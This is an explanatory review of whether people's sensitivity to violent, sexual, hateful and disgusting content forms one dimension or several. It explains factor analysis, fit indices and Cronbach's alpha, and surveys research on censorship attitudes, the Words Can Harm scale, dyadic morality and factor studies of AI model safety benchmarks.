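# Is sensitivity to harmful content one dimension or many?

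## What sensitivity means and how its dimensions are counted

Sensitivity to harmful content is how readily violent, sexual, hateful or shocking material disturbs a person, strikes them as harmful, or makes them want it limited. Tolerance is its opposite. People's sensitivity varies widely, and film classifiers, parents, social media companies and AI developers all make decisions that depend on these differences. Psychologists and media researchers measure them mostly with questionnaires, and they disagree about how many scores are needed to describe one person's sensitivity. If people who mind one kind of content usually mind the others too, a single score captures most of the differences between people. If they don't, describing each person's sensitivity takes several scores.

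Imagine two people, Ines and Karl. Ines leaves the room when a film shows an open wound, but sex scenes don't bother her. Karl watches surgery documentaries over dinner but switches off at the first sex scene. Their average sensitivity across the two kinds of content is about the same, but a filter set to that average would suit neither of them. Finding out how common such people are requires statistical analysis of whole populations.

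### Four kinds of content, three responses

This report covers four kinds of content: violence (fights, injury, killing), sexual material (from nudity to pornography), hate speech (attacks on people for their race, religion or another group trait), and shocking or disgusting imagery (corpses, wounds, bodily waste). These categories overlap, since a photograph of a mutilated body, for example, is both violent and disgusting. If a researcher classifies it as violence, sensitivity to violence and sensitivity to disgusting imagery will correlate partly because of that classification.

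Studies also differ in the response they ask about. Felt offence is how much a person says the content would upset or offend them. Perceived harm is how much damage they think it does, to themselves or to others. Support for restriction is how strongly they want it banned, removed or limited for everyone. Philosophers of law have long distinguished offence from harm. John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets the state limit a person's freedom only to protect others from harm, while the offence principle also allows limits on conduct that causes anger, disgust or other unpleasant emotions in others.

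Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, measured all three with survey questions answered on a scale from 1 to 7. American adults rated how much pornography would offend them (felt offence), how likely viewing it was to make them, or most other Americans, sexually promiscuous (perceived harm), and how much they would support censoring it (support for restriction). Parallel questions covered beer commercials and graphic violence. A person's answers to the three kinds of question can easily differ. Someone may find pornography repellent but think it harmless and oppose any ban on it, and someone who enjoys violent films may still worry about their effect on teenagers.

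### From correlations to factors

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement in relative position. Among the 727 adults in Zhang's second survey, felt offence at graphic violence correlated at 0.64 with support for censoring it and at 0.42 with the belief that it makes other people violent. Both correlations are substantial but well below 1, so a study of felt offence can't substitute for a study of perceived harm.

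Now take an invented survey in which each person gets one score for each of the four kinds of content. Four scores make six pairs, and so six correlations. Two patterns are worth comparing. (The pairing of sexual material with hate speech is arbitrary.)

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Violence with shocking imagery | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sexual material with hate speech | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0.6 | 0.1 |
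| Eigenvalues | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.8, 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

The eigenvalues in the last row summarize what the correlations have in common. Standardizing each score gives it a variance (its spread across people) of 1, so the four scores have a total variance of 4. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the four scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance that another such sum can have while being uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. The four eigenvalues add up to the total variance of 4.

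In pattern A the best sum weights all four scores equally, at one half each. It measures a person's overall sensitivity, and its variance is 2.8, or 70% of the total, far more than that of any other combination. In pattern B the equal-weighted sum has a variance of 1.8. The second-best combination, with a variance of 1.4, adds the scores for violence and shocking imagery and subtracts those for sexual material and hate speech. This combination separates Ines from Karl. Its variance in pattern A is 0.4, because people there differ mainly in how much they mind all four kinds of content and hardly at all in which kinds they mind.

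Psychologists explain such patterns with factors, which are unobserved traits inferred from correlations between answers. A loading is the strength of the link between a question and a factor, usually between 0 and 1. Two questions that depend on the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings. Pattern A therefore fits a single factor on which each kind of content has a loading of about 0.77, since 0.77 × 0.77 is roughly 0.6. Pattern B needs two factors, one for each pair. A general factor, like the one in Pattern A, influences answers about every kind of content, while a specific factor influences answers about only one kind.

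The simplest rule for counting is to keep as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single question does. This rule correctly gives one factor for pattern A and two for pattern B. It does badly with real data because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1, even when the answers are unrelated. Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023), in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, call it outdated. The usual replacement is parallel analysis, in which the researcher generates many sets of random numbers with the same number of people and questions as the real data, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors whose real eigenvalue is larger than the random average in the same position. According to *Risky Business*, a paper on the factor analysis of survey data, comparisons of the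 methods consistently favour parallel analysis.

A German survey of disgust shows how much the choice of rule matters. In *Domains of disgust sensitivity*, Petrowski, Paul and colleagues (2010) gave 37 questions to a representative sample of 2,473 people, asking how disgusting it would be, for example, to touch a dead body or smell vomit. In one half of the sample, the first five eigenvalues were 14.53, 2.57, 1.52, 1.39 and 1.04. The corresponding averages from random data were 1.34, 1.30, 1.27, 1.25 and 1.23. The above-1 rule therefore yields at least five factors, and parallel analysis yields four. Petrowski and colleagues settled on three, because the fourth had few questions of its own and was hard to interpret. One could also argue for a single factor, because the first eigenvalue is more than five times the second. Since the same answers can support all four counts, we also need to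 ask how much each further dimension adds.

### What a correlation means for individuals

A correlation of 0.6 sounds like strong evidence for a single sensitivity. It still leaves plenty of room for people like Ines and Karl. Suppose two sensitivities, to gore and to sex, each follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and together form the standard two-dimensional version of it. Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) set out in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, then gives the chance that a person is above the median on both:

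P(above on both) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

By symmetry the chance of being below on both is the same. Take the two away from 1 and what remains is the share of people who are above the median on one sensitivity and below it on the other:

share who cross = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

This share is 50% when r is 0, the same as the chance that two coin tosses differ. It falls to about 40% at r = 0.3 and 30% at r = 0.6, and is still about 14% at r = 0.9. It includes crossings in both directions, so at r = 0.6 roughly 15% of people resemble Ines and another 15% resemble Karl.

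In Zhang's first survey, of 544 students in Hawai'i, felt offence at pornography and felt offence at media violence correlated at 0.58. The formula again gives a crossing share of about 30%, though answers on a seven-point scale are only roughly normal.

That number would be lower with a stricter test or less noise in the answers. Many of those who cross the median barely cross it. A stricter test would count only people in the most sensitive quarter for one kind of content and the least sensitive quarter for the other. Under the same assumptions, only about 2% of people pass it at r = 0.6, compared with about 7% at r = 0.3 and 12.5% at r = 0. So mild versions of Ines and Karl are common at the correlations that surveys tend to report, but sharp ones are rare. People also misread questions and answer differently on different days, which weakens any correlation. If noise makes up 20% of the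 variance in each score, an observed correlation of 0.6 implies one of 0.75 between the underlying sensitivities, and the share of people who cross the median drops to 23%.

### Two models and how well they fit

Eigenvalues suggest how many factors there are. To test a particular structure, researchers use confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which questions depend on which factors, estimate the loadings, and check how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data.

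The one-factor model holds that a person's answer to each question depends on one general sensitivity plus something peculiar to that question:

xᵢ = λᵢG + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the person's score on question i, G is their general sensitivity, λᵢ is the question's loading, and eᵢ is everything else, including noise. If the model is right, two people with the same G differ in their answers only by chance, separately on each question, and the differences between Ines and Karl would be flukes.

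In the correlated-factors model each question depends on the factor for its own kind of content, and the factors may correlate with one another:

xᵢ = λᵢFₖ + eᵢ, with correlation φ between any two factors

Fₖ is the person's sensitivity to the kind of content that question i is about, and each pair of factors has its own correlation, φ. Much of the dispute over one dimension or many is about the size of φ. If φ is 1, the factors merge and the model reduces to the one-factor model, while if φ is 0, a person's sensitivity to violence is uncorrelated with their sensitivity to sex. Pattern B fits two factors with loadings of 0.77 and a φ of about 0.17, which makes them nearly separate traits. Most real estimates fall between 0 and 1, and researchers can then fit second-order models, which place a general factor above the specific ones, or bifactor models, which place it alongside them.

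No model reproduces real data exactly, so researchers grade the misfit. They start from χ² (chi-squared), the total discrepancy between the model and the data, and the degrees of freedom, df, which count how many independent facts about the data the model could have got wrong. A correct model has a χ² of about df. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) takes the excess and adjusts it for the number of people, N:

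RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / ((N − 1) × df)), or zero if χ² is below df

The CFI (comparative fit index) compares the same excess misfit with that of a baseline model in which no two answers are related. A CFI of 0.75 means that the model has removed three quarters of the baseline's excess misfit. The SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is more intuitive, since it is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts. A single factor brings the SRMR to zero for pattern A but cannot bring it below about 0.18 for pattern B, whatever the loadings.

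The table below gives the conventional cut-offs for these three, as listed in *The effects of school psychological capital and achievement emotions on behavioral engagement*, a 2025 study of mathematics pupils in China. The last row is Cronbach's alpha, which is a different kind of measure.

| Measure | What it expresses | Usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model with no correlations; 1 is perfect | 0.95 good, 0.90 adequate |
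| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom; 0 is perfect | 0.06 good, 0.08 adequate |
| SRMR | Typical error in the predicted correlations; 0 is perfect | 0.08 good, 0.10 adequate |
| Cronbach's alpha | Consistency of the total score; 1 is the maximum | 0.70 acceptable, 0.90 excellent |

These conventions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. When Petrowski and colleagues tested a single disgust factor on the other half of their sample, χ² was 5,296 on 629 degrees of freedom among 1,206 people, which makes the RMSEA 0.079, barely adequate. The SRMR was good at 0.068, but the CFI was poor at 0.750. Three correlated factors did better on all three measures (RMSEA 0.067, SRMR 0.061, CFI 0.82), but the CFI was well below 0.90, and the factors correlated at between 0.71 and 0.88. It is fair to read that result as three kinds of disgust, and nearly as fair to read it as one disposition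 with some local variation.

The conventions for judging model fit are loose. Goretzko and colleagues collected the best-fitting model from each of 220 papers in the journal *Psychological Assessment* and found that 64.5% were unacceptable under one published set of cut-offs, but only 9% under a more lenient set. They also warn that weak questions can make a model look better than it is, because low loadings mean there is less correlation for the model to mispredict. It is safer to use the fit measures mainly to compare rival models on the same data, and to put less weight on whether any one model meets a cut-off.

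### Why a high alpha does not prove one dimension

Cronbach's alpha deserves separate treatment because so many questionnaires report it, often as if it settled the matter. It estimates how reliable a total score is, judging by how strongly the questions correlate with each other. The standardised version, which *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out, needs only the number of questions, k, and their average correlation, r̄:

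α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Alpha depends on the average correlation between questions, not on how the correlations are arranged, which is what distinguishes one factor from two. Alpha also rises with the number of questions. Suppose a survey has ten questions about gore and ten about sex, with correlations of 0.6 within each set and 0.1 between them. The average correlation is about 0.34 and alpha is 0.91, "excellent" by the usual standard, even though the total score combines two almost unrelated traits. If the correlation between the sets were zero, alpha would still be 0.89.

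Some researchers mistake a high alpha for evidence that an instrument measures a single construct. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that reported alphas of 0.90 to 0.92 and concluded that its instrument measured one construct. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* calls internal consistency "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for measuring a single trait. The German disgust questionnaire has an alpha of 0.95 for its total score, yet the one-factor model fit it poorly, with a CFI of 0.750.

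A total score can still be meaningful when a test measures more than one factor. *When Cronbach's alpha does (not) indicate the reliability of domain-specific knowledge tests* cites Lee Cronbach's own account, which allowed for tests with several factors in which one accounts for most of the differences between people. A general sensitivity score could be useful in the same way, even if there are also specific sensitivities.

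### Content, people and AI models

"Is harm one dimension?" can mean three different things, depending on whether the researcher is trying to rank pieces of content, people or AI models.

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) ranked 66 types of harmful post by severity. They asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries how large a fine the poster deserved, how much Facebook should spend to remove the post at once, and how upsetting the post was. Each type's severity score was the average of the two sums of money. In the United States, images of child exploitation scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait, but only 1.9 times as high on the five-point question about upset, which leaves little room to separate the most upsetting types. Each country's averages gave an order from least to most severe,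 but no two countries had the same order.

A ranking like that doesn't show that people differ along one dimension, because the ranking uses averages, while factors come from correlations. If everyone in pattern B raised their rating of hate speech by two points, hate speech would move up the ranking, but every correlation would stay the same. A population of people like Ines and Karl can therefore produce the same severity scale as one with a single general sensitivity.

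In studies of AI, each model takes the place of a survey respondent, and its score reflects how it handles a set of test prompts. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the responses of 192 language models to eight safety tests and ran the factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, instead call model safety mainly one-dimensional, because the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second across 61 model configurations. On another set of prompts, however, the ratio fell to a borderline 3.31.

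The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 7.37 came from prompts that all tried to get a harmful answer, so the analysis could only detect differences in how models resist such attempts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also included harmless requests that look dangerous and questions that test truthfulness, and they found that truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The number of factors depends on what the test includes, for people as much as for models. For example, a questionnaire with no questions about sex can't reveal a separate sensitivity to it. Neither result bears on Ines and Karl, since a model that refuses every kind of harmful request in the same way could still serve a public whose sensitivities differ by type of content.

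## The view that people have one general sensitivity

The simplest account of why people differ is that some mind all kinds of harmful content more than others do. If so, someone who wants racist posts taken down will usually dislike gory films and pornography too, and people like Ines and Karl, who mind one kind but not another, will be unusual. Answers to a broad survey should look like pattern A, with one large eigenvalue and the rest small.

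Few researchers explicitly defend this view. Its best support comes from research on narrower topics, mainly attitudes to censorship and beliefs about hurtful speech, and from a theory that all moral judgements depend on perceived harm.

### Censorship as a single attitude

In 1992 Hense and Wright published the Attitudes Toward Censorship Questionnaire, which measures support for censorship as a single attitude. High scorers tended to be authoritarian and politically conservative, with conventional views about the family. Conservatives may be more willing to restrict material of any kind, or the questionnaire may have made people think of material that conservatives dislike.

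In *Political Ideology and Attitudes Toward Censorship*, Suedfeld, Steel and Schmidt (1994) gave university students a version of the questionnaire reworded to describe the material as racist, sexist or violent. The students who most favoured censorship still scored high on authoritarianism, political conservatism and conventional family ideology, as the general view predicts, but they scored low on economic conservatism. Support for censorship was strongest among supporters of the most left-wing of Canada's major federal parties, who would probably have been less eager to censor blasphemy.

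In the factor analysis, one factor accounted for most of the variance. It combined support for censoring racist material, sexist material and depictions of sexual violence, and Suedfeld and colleagues named it "Politically Correct Puritanism". This result suggests that attitudes to racism and to sexual violence go together, but it is weak evidence for a single general sensitivity. Most of the material offended roughly the same set of values, so the questionnaire had little chance of revealing a second set.

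They also worried about questions that name no particular content. A student who has answered several questions about racist books, and then reads that censorship is sometimes necessary, will probably still be thinking of racist books. The student's answer to the general question will then agree with the answers to the specific ones, even if the student has no general attitude to censorship. They concluded that both versions of the questionnaire may measure how people feel about material that violates a particular moral outlook.

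*Political Ideologies And Support For Censorship* (Fisher, Lilie and Evans, 1999) reports two studies, one of 381 university students and the other a statewide survey of 295 adults. In both, support for censorship was "somewhat consistent" across messages and images with different political content, and conservatives generally supported it more, whatever the content. The paper also proposes replacing the single left-right scale with two fairly independent dimensions of ideology. Students can then be conservative about the family and left-wing about the economy without being inconsistent.

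The consistency is the more important result here, because conservatives could score higher on every kind of material even if, within each political camp, a person's reaction to one kind did not predict their reaction to another. But people were only "somewhat" consistent, and the material varied in its politics, so someone who would censor both left-wing and right-wing messages may still have no objection to gore.

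Later research on free speech found similar consistency over a much longer period. PsyPost's *Higher cognitive ability and other psychological factors predict support for free speech* describes an analysis of 21 waves of the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, from 1974 to 2018. People with higher vocabulary scores were more willing to let communists, racists and opponents of religion speak in public, publish books and teach. In follow-up studies, people with higher cognitive ability tended to support free speech for all the groups studied, including those they didn't favour.

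The same research shows why support for restriction is an awkward measure of sensitivity. People with high cognitive ability still found some of the speech objectionable but were less inclined to ban it. The consistency in their answers may reflect a principle about free speech rather than general sensitivity.

Research on political correctness bears more directly on sensitivity. Scientific American's *The Personality of Political Correctness* describes two dimensions of political correctness. People high on one, the "PC-Authoritarians", favour censoring offensive material and punishing wrongdoers harshly, which the article attributes to an "indiscriminate or general sensitivity to offense". But this is an interpretation of their political attitudes. To show that their sensitivity is indiscriminate, researchers would need to ask them about gore and sex too.

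### The belief that words can harm

The most thorough recent study of a single trait in this area, *The words can harm scale* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2026), tested a ten-item questionnaire on the belief that words can cause lasting psychological damage. The participants were 956 American adults, recruited online in proportions that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 100, with statements such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read". Agreement averaged 45 for that statement and 77 for one saying that words can heal other people or permanently harm them.

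The answers to the ten items are consistent with each other. All ten load on a single factor, with loadings between 0.67 and 0.83, and that factor explains 55.1% of the variance. Cronbach's alpha is 0.92, which for ten items implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between them. Two weeks later, 756 of the participants answered the same questions again, and their two scores correlated at 0.80, so the scale measures a fairly stable difference between people.

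It is less clear whether the questionnaire measures exactly one difference between people. Parallel analysis allowed up to three factors, but Pratt and colleagues kept one because the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first. They then tested a one-factor model on the follow-up answers. The SRMR was good at 0.06 and the CFI, at 0.89, fell just short of adequate, but the RMSEA was 0.14, far above the usual limit of 0.08. Because the follow-up answers came from the same people, the test shows that the structure lasts for two weeks, but not whether it would hold in a new sample.

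The poor RMSEA is weaker evidence against a single factor than it looks, because loadings this high make small errors in the predicted correlations easier to detect. One likely source of error is that three of the ten items are about reading, so they probably share something the others lack. The results suggest one large factor with some smaller clusters inside it.

The scores also correlate with a wide range of other measures:

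| Measure | Correlation with the belief that words can harm |
|---|---|
| Support for top-down censorship | 0.52 |
| Concern for political correctness | 0.42 |
| Support for trigger warnings | 0.42 |
| Own perceived vulnerability to trauma | 0.40 |
| Support for classrooms as safe spaces | 0.38 |
| Belief in the importance of silencing others | 0.36 |
| Self-rated empathy | 0.32 |
| Fear of anxiety symptoms | 0.32 |
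| Liberal political ideology | 0.29 |
| Emotional stability | −0.18 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | −0.05 |

Someone who believes in a general sensitivity can find a good deal of support in this table. The belief that words can harm predicts support for trigger warnings much better than political ideology does (0.42 against 0.19), and it also better predicts belief in silencing others (0.36 against 0.18). If attitudes to offensive speech depended only on political allegiance, ideology should predict them better. Teachers also use trigger warnings before material on genocide or sexual violence, so people who think words can harm seem to be cautious about some violent and sexual subjects as well as insults.

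A general sensitivity would presumably stem from temperament. People who score high on the scale report more anxiety and depression, and they rate themselves as more empathic. People with broad concepts of bullying and prejudice (measured by the Harm Concept Breadth Scale) also rate themselves as more empathic. Pratt and colleagues suggest that an underlying trait such as neuroticism may produce both the belief that words can harm and the distress. They also consider whether abuse teaches people that words harm, or whether the belief itself makes people more fragile. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right. Temperament accounts for only a small part of the variation in the belief, since a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variance and one of −0.18 to about 3%.

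The correlation of 0.52 with support for top-down censorship is the highest in the table, but it comes from a measure of left-wing authoritarianism. One statement in that measure is that the government should shut down right-wing websites with hateful views. Someone who strongly agrees with it may not want to restrict pornography or horror films.

### Moral judgement and perceived harm

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) argues that people judge an act immoral to the extent that they see an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. The agent and the victim are the "dyad". The theory would apply to any content people object to on moral grounds, not only hurtful words. Breaking a norm and provoking bad feelings also contribute to moral judgement, but perceived harm separates the immoral from the merely unpleasant. In the paper's example, an adult who spits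 in their own soup at a restaurant before eating it does something disgusting that breaks a norm but isn't seriously immoral.

In this theory, harm is a matter of perception and degree. Schein and Gray cite experiments in which people judged as quickly as they could whether various acts were harmful. They took about 600 milliseconds for murder and rape, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for gossip, and the order was much the same when they judged whether the acts were immoral. When other participants had to name something morally wrong, more than 90% gave an example of harm, such as murder or abuse.

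The debate over pornography shows how the theory explains disagreement. Opponents see exploited performers, while defenders see adults making a reasonable living. According to Schein and Gray, both sides apply the same test but differ in who they see as acting and who they see as suffering. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) extends the argument to differences between cultures. In a 2025 interview with Deseret News, Gray said that people agree about protecting others from harm but disagree about what is harmful and who is vulnerable.

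There is some evidence that perceived harm affects support for restriction too. Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray (2025), in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, found that Americans say they support free speech but will censor ideas that seem harmful and false, often those of their political opponents. In one of their five studies, an exercise in sharing experiences of harm made students less likely to see controversial speakers' ideas about guns as harmful and false, which in turn made the students less willing to censor them.

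#### Are there harmless wrongs?

The main objection to the theory is that people condemn acts that hurt nobody. In a 2000 experiment, Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy described a brother and sister who secretly have consensual sex, and told participants that no harm came of it. Participants still condemned the act but struggled to say why. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people judge purity separately from harm, an idea that moral foundations theory develops.

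Schein and Gray reply that participants never agreed with the experimenters that the act was harmless. In an earlier study of adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil, 64% thought consensual incest deserved punishment and 59% identified someone it harmed. When Royzman and colleagues later repeated the 2000 experiment, participants did not believe that the sex would have no bad consequences, even after an experimenter argued the point in person.

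Gray, Schein and Ward found that people saw more harm in supposedly harmless acts, such as rubbing excrement on a Bible, when they had to answer quickly. This counts against the sceptical view that people invent the victims afterwards to justify their disgust, since they should then see more harm when they have time to think. In another study, ratings of harm correlated at 0.70 with moral condemnation of acts such as rolling around in urine. That correlation is less decisive than it seems, because Schein and Gray hold that the influence runs both ways, with people also seeing harm in acts they already think are wrong.

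A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. In *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) point out that "harmful" and "cruel" often already imply that an act is wrong or unjust. So they asked whether an act caused someone pain or reduced someone's wellbeing, and asked separately about injustice, impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority. Two samples of American adults (206 and 251 people) and 414 Greek students rated ten acts. The researchers then calculated how strongly each perception predicted the judgement of wrongness with the others held constant.

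Impurity predicted the wrongness of consensual incest with a weight of 0.66 in the first American sample, 0.59 in the second and 0.42 in the Greek sample. The weights for harm were 0.07, −0.01 and 0.07, none distinguishable from zero. Injustice predicted wrongness for all ten acts in two samples and for nine in the third, while harm did so much less consistently.

This is strong evidence against the theory if harm means pain or loss of wellbeing. But Schein and Gray also count damage to a person's soul or to society, which someone might see in incest without thinking that it caused anyone pain. This broader definition protects the theory, but the more kinds of damage count as harm, the closer "people condemn what they think harmful" comes to "people condemn what they think bad". The impurity measure has a similar weakness, since half of it was about whether the act made the person feel sick.

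### From one template to one dimension

Even if Schein and Gray are right that everyone judges content by the harm they see in it, it wouldn't follow that people have one general sensitivity. Ines might think gore damages viewers and pornography is harmless, while Karl thinks the reverse. If each condemns only what they see as harmful, both fit the theory, yet they disagree about both kinds of content. If everyone judged this way, moral judgement would correlate perfectly with perceived harm for each kind of content, but judgements of gore could still be unrelated to judgements of pornography. Sensitivity is a single dimension only if people who see more harm in one kind of content also see more in the others.

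The newest defence of dyadic morality, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this view is only partly true. It reports twelve studies of whom people consider especially vulnerable to mistreatment. The potential victims fell into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and their oppressors, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more evenly spread among individuals. These findings may support a universal, harm-based morality, as Womick and colleagues argue, but someone who thinks minorities are especially vulnerable has a reason to mind racist posts and no particular reason to mind nudity.

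Because judgments of harm and wrongness influence each other, a person's sensitivities could even diverge. If Karl already thinks pornography is wrong, he will come to see more harm in it, which will make it seem worse still, but this process doesn't change his view of surgery films. The theory also doesn't cover some reactions to shocking imagery, since a photograph of an operation can sicken people who see no wrongdoer in it.

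The questionnaires leave a similar gap. Every item of the Words Can Harm Scale is about words, so it can't show that people who fear hurtful words are also more sensitive to sex or gore. The various "general" scales may not even measure the same thing. The students who favoured censorship in 1994 scored high on authoritarianism, and Fisher and colleagues found more support for censorship among conservatives. In 2026, the people who believed most strongly that words can harm were more often liberal, and this belief was almost unrelated to right-wing authoritarianism. The difference may partly reflect the decades between the studies, or the fact that some asked about harm and others about censorship. But if all these scales measured one lasting sensitivity, similar people should score high on each of them.

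Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with any of the ten items on the Words Can Harm Scale raises a person's score, so this habit would raise their answers to all ten and look like part of the common factor. It could explain why high scorers rated themselves as more empathic but also scored slightly higher on a separate measure of lacking empathy (a correlation of 0.08). Pratt and colleagues suggest an equally plausible explanation, that the second measure is about empathy for one's adversaries.

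A habit of agreeing with statements can make unrelated sensitivities appear correlated. For example, a questionnaire might have ten items about gore and ten about sex, each with a loading of 0.7 on its own sensitivity, where the two sensitivities are unrelated. If every item also has a loading of 0.3 on the habit of agreeing, this adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to each correlation between items, and the two total scores correlate at about 0.14. With a loading of 0.4, they correlate at about 0.23. Researchers can largely cancel the effect by reversing half the items, for instance by asking whether people agree that no book could do anyone lasting damage.

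A habit of that size could make two unrelated sensitivities look weakly related, but it couldn't produce the average correlation of 0.53 between the items of the Words Can Harm Scale. Its effect is also much smaller than the correlation of 0.58 that Zhang found between how offended students felt by pornography and by media violence. Zhang's result is more direct evidence for a general sensitivity than anything in the research on censorship or hurtful words, because Zhang measured the same people's reactions to two kinds of content.

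## The view that sex, violence and hate are separate sensitivities

Zhang found a correlation of 0.58 between felt offence at pornography and at media violence, so differences in how much violence offends people account for only about a third (0.58² = 0.34) of the differences in how much pornography offends them. Noise in the answers accounts for part of the remainder. On the view that sex, violence and hate are separate sensitivities, much of the rest comes from people having a stable attitude to each kind of content, with different causes for each attitude.

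The more plausible version of this view is that the sensitivities correlate but remain distinct, since Zhang's result rules out the most extreme version, in which they are unrelated (a φ of 0). If they are distinct, questions about one kind of content should correlate more strongly with each other than with questions about another kind. Personality traits and beliefs should also predict sensitivity to some kinds of content better than to others. Most studies of these predictions measure support for restriction, so their results reflect people's principles about free speech as well as their sensitivities.

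### Sexual and violent media

*Correlates of support for censorship of sexual, sexually violent, and violent media* (Fisher, Cook and Shirkey, 1994) reports a telephone survey of 304 adults in Seminole County, Florida. Depending on the question, 71% to 77% would ban sexually violent media, and 47% to 54% would ban violent media with no sexual content. Fewer would ban sexually explicit material without violence (32% for films and 28% for videotapes).

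A principal components analysis, which uses eigenvalues in the same way as the example of patterns A and B, gave two clear factors. One was support for banning sexual media, and the other was support for banning violent and sexually violent media. Someone who wanted to ban rape scenes was more likely to want other violence banned than films of consensual sex.

Only 23.5% of the 1,291 eligible adults reached by the survey's interviewers completed the interview. The county had a local campaign against pornography, and people with strong feelings about it may have been more willing to talk. That makes the percentages unreliable, though it needn't create two factors where there is only one. A bigger concern is that the questions about films and videotapes were nearly identical. Answers to such questions correlate strongly whatever people's sensitivities are, and can produce a factor of their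 own.

The correlation between two yes-or-no answers also depends on how many people support each ban. Suppose a single scale of strictness fits perfectly, so that everyone who would ban explicit films would also ban sexually violent ones. If 30% want the first ban and 74% the second, the correlation still can't exceed 0.39. Part of the gap between sex and sexual violence could therefore be an artefact of these percentages. But this doesn't explain why non-sexual violence went with sexual violence. About half the respondents would ban non-sexual violence, so on a perfect scale of strictness it would correlate slightly more with the answers about sex (0.65) than with those about sexual violence (0.59).

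Fisher, Cook and Shirkey also found that sexual conservatism, authoritarianism, stereotyped views of sex roles, age, gender, concern about the effects of pornography and support for the local campaign all correlated more strongly with support for censoring sexual media than with support for censoring violent media. A single general sensitivity could produce the same pattern. If questions about sex had a loading of 0.8 on general sensitivity and questions about violence a loading of 0.5, a trait that correlated at 0.4 with general sensitivity would correlate at 0.32 with the first and 0.20 with the second. The two correlations would have the same ratio for every other trait. A trait that predicted attitudes to violence better than attitudes to sex would have been stronger evidence for separate sensitivities, but several of the traits in the survey were themselves about sex.

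American obscenity law covers only sexual material, however violent a film is. In *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether the public makes the same distinction. They randomly assigned 123 adults from the Memphis area to watch one of three sexually explicit films from a local obscenity case, an hour of clips from R-rated films showing violence against women, or an ordinary film for comparison. Showing people the material avoids a weakness of telephone surveys, in which respondents may picture very different things when an interviewer mentions a violent film.

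| Share who found it acceptable for adults to obtain and view such material | Before viewing | After viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit films | 81% | 77% |
| Violent clips | 79% | 58% |

Acceptance of the sex films barely changed, while acceptance of the violent clips fell by 21 points. Linz and colleagues then asked those who had seen the sex films to imagine the same film with bondage and simulated rape. On a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 8 (not acceptable), the average rating rose from 3.6 to 5.4. As in Florida, people objected more to violence than to explicitness.

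The groups were small, with only about 25 people watching the violent clips, so the final gap of 19 points between the two kinds of film has a margin of error of about 22 points. The volunteers were also more tolerant than the public. In a telephone survey of the same area, 57% found sexually explicit videos acceptable, and nearly as many, 53%, accepted violent ones. Even a large and certain gap would only show that violence disturbs the average viewer more than sex does. Each person saw only one kind of film, so the experiment can't show whether the people who accepted the sex films would also have accepted the violent ones.

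### Pornography and hate speech

Some critics object to pornography and hate speech for the same reason. Downs (2006), in *Predictors of the importance of freedom of speech*, describes their argument that unrestricted speech harms oppressed groups, as pornography harms women and hateful speech harms ethnic minorities. People who accept this argument should want to limit both, but those who object to pornography because they think sex should be private don't have that reason to object to hate speech.

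The Florida survey suggests that the second kind of objection was more common there. People who rejected stereotyped sex roles were less supportive of censoring sexual media, and less concerned about its effects, than either religious fundamentalists or the other respondents. Fisher, Cook and Shirkey had expected this group to worry about pornography, as some feminists do.

Jennifer Lambe, a communication researcher at the University of Delaware, designed a questionnaire that allows direct comparisons between kinds of expression. In *Public censorship attitudes*, Lambe explains that her Willingness to Censor scale has 49 items, based on theory and case law about the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The current version pairs each of seven kinds of expression (pornography, hate speech, political speech, speech about abortion, defamation, commercial speech and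 speech that raises privacy issues) with each of seven media, from demonstrations and newspapers to television and the internet. For example, one item might be about hate speech in a newspaper and another about pornography on cable television.

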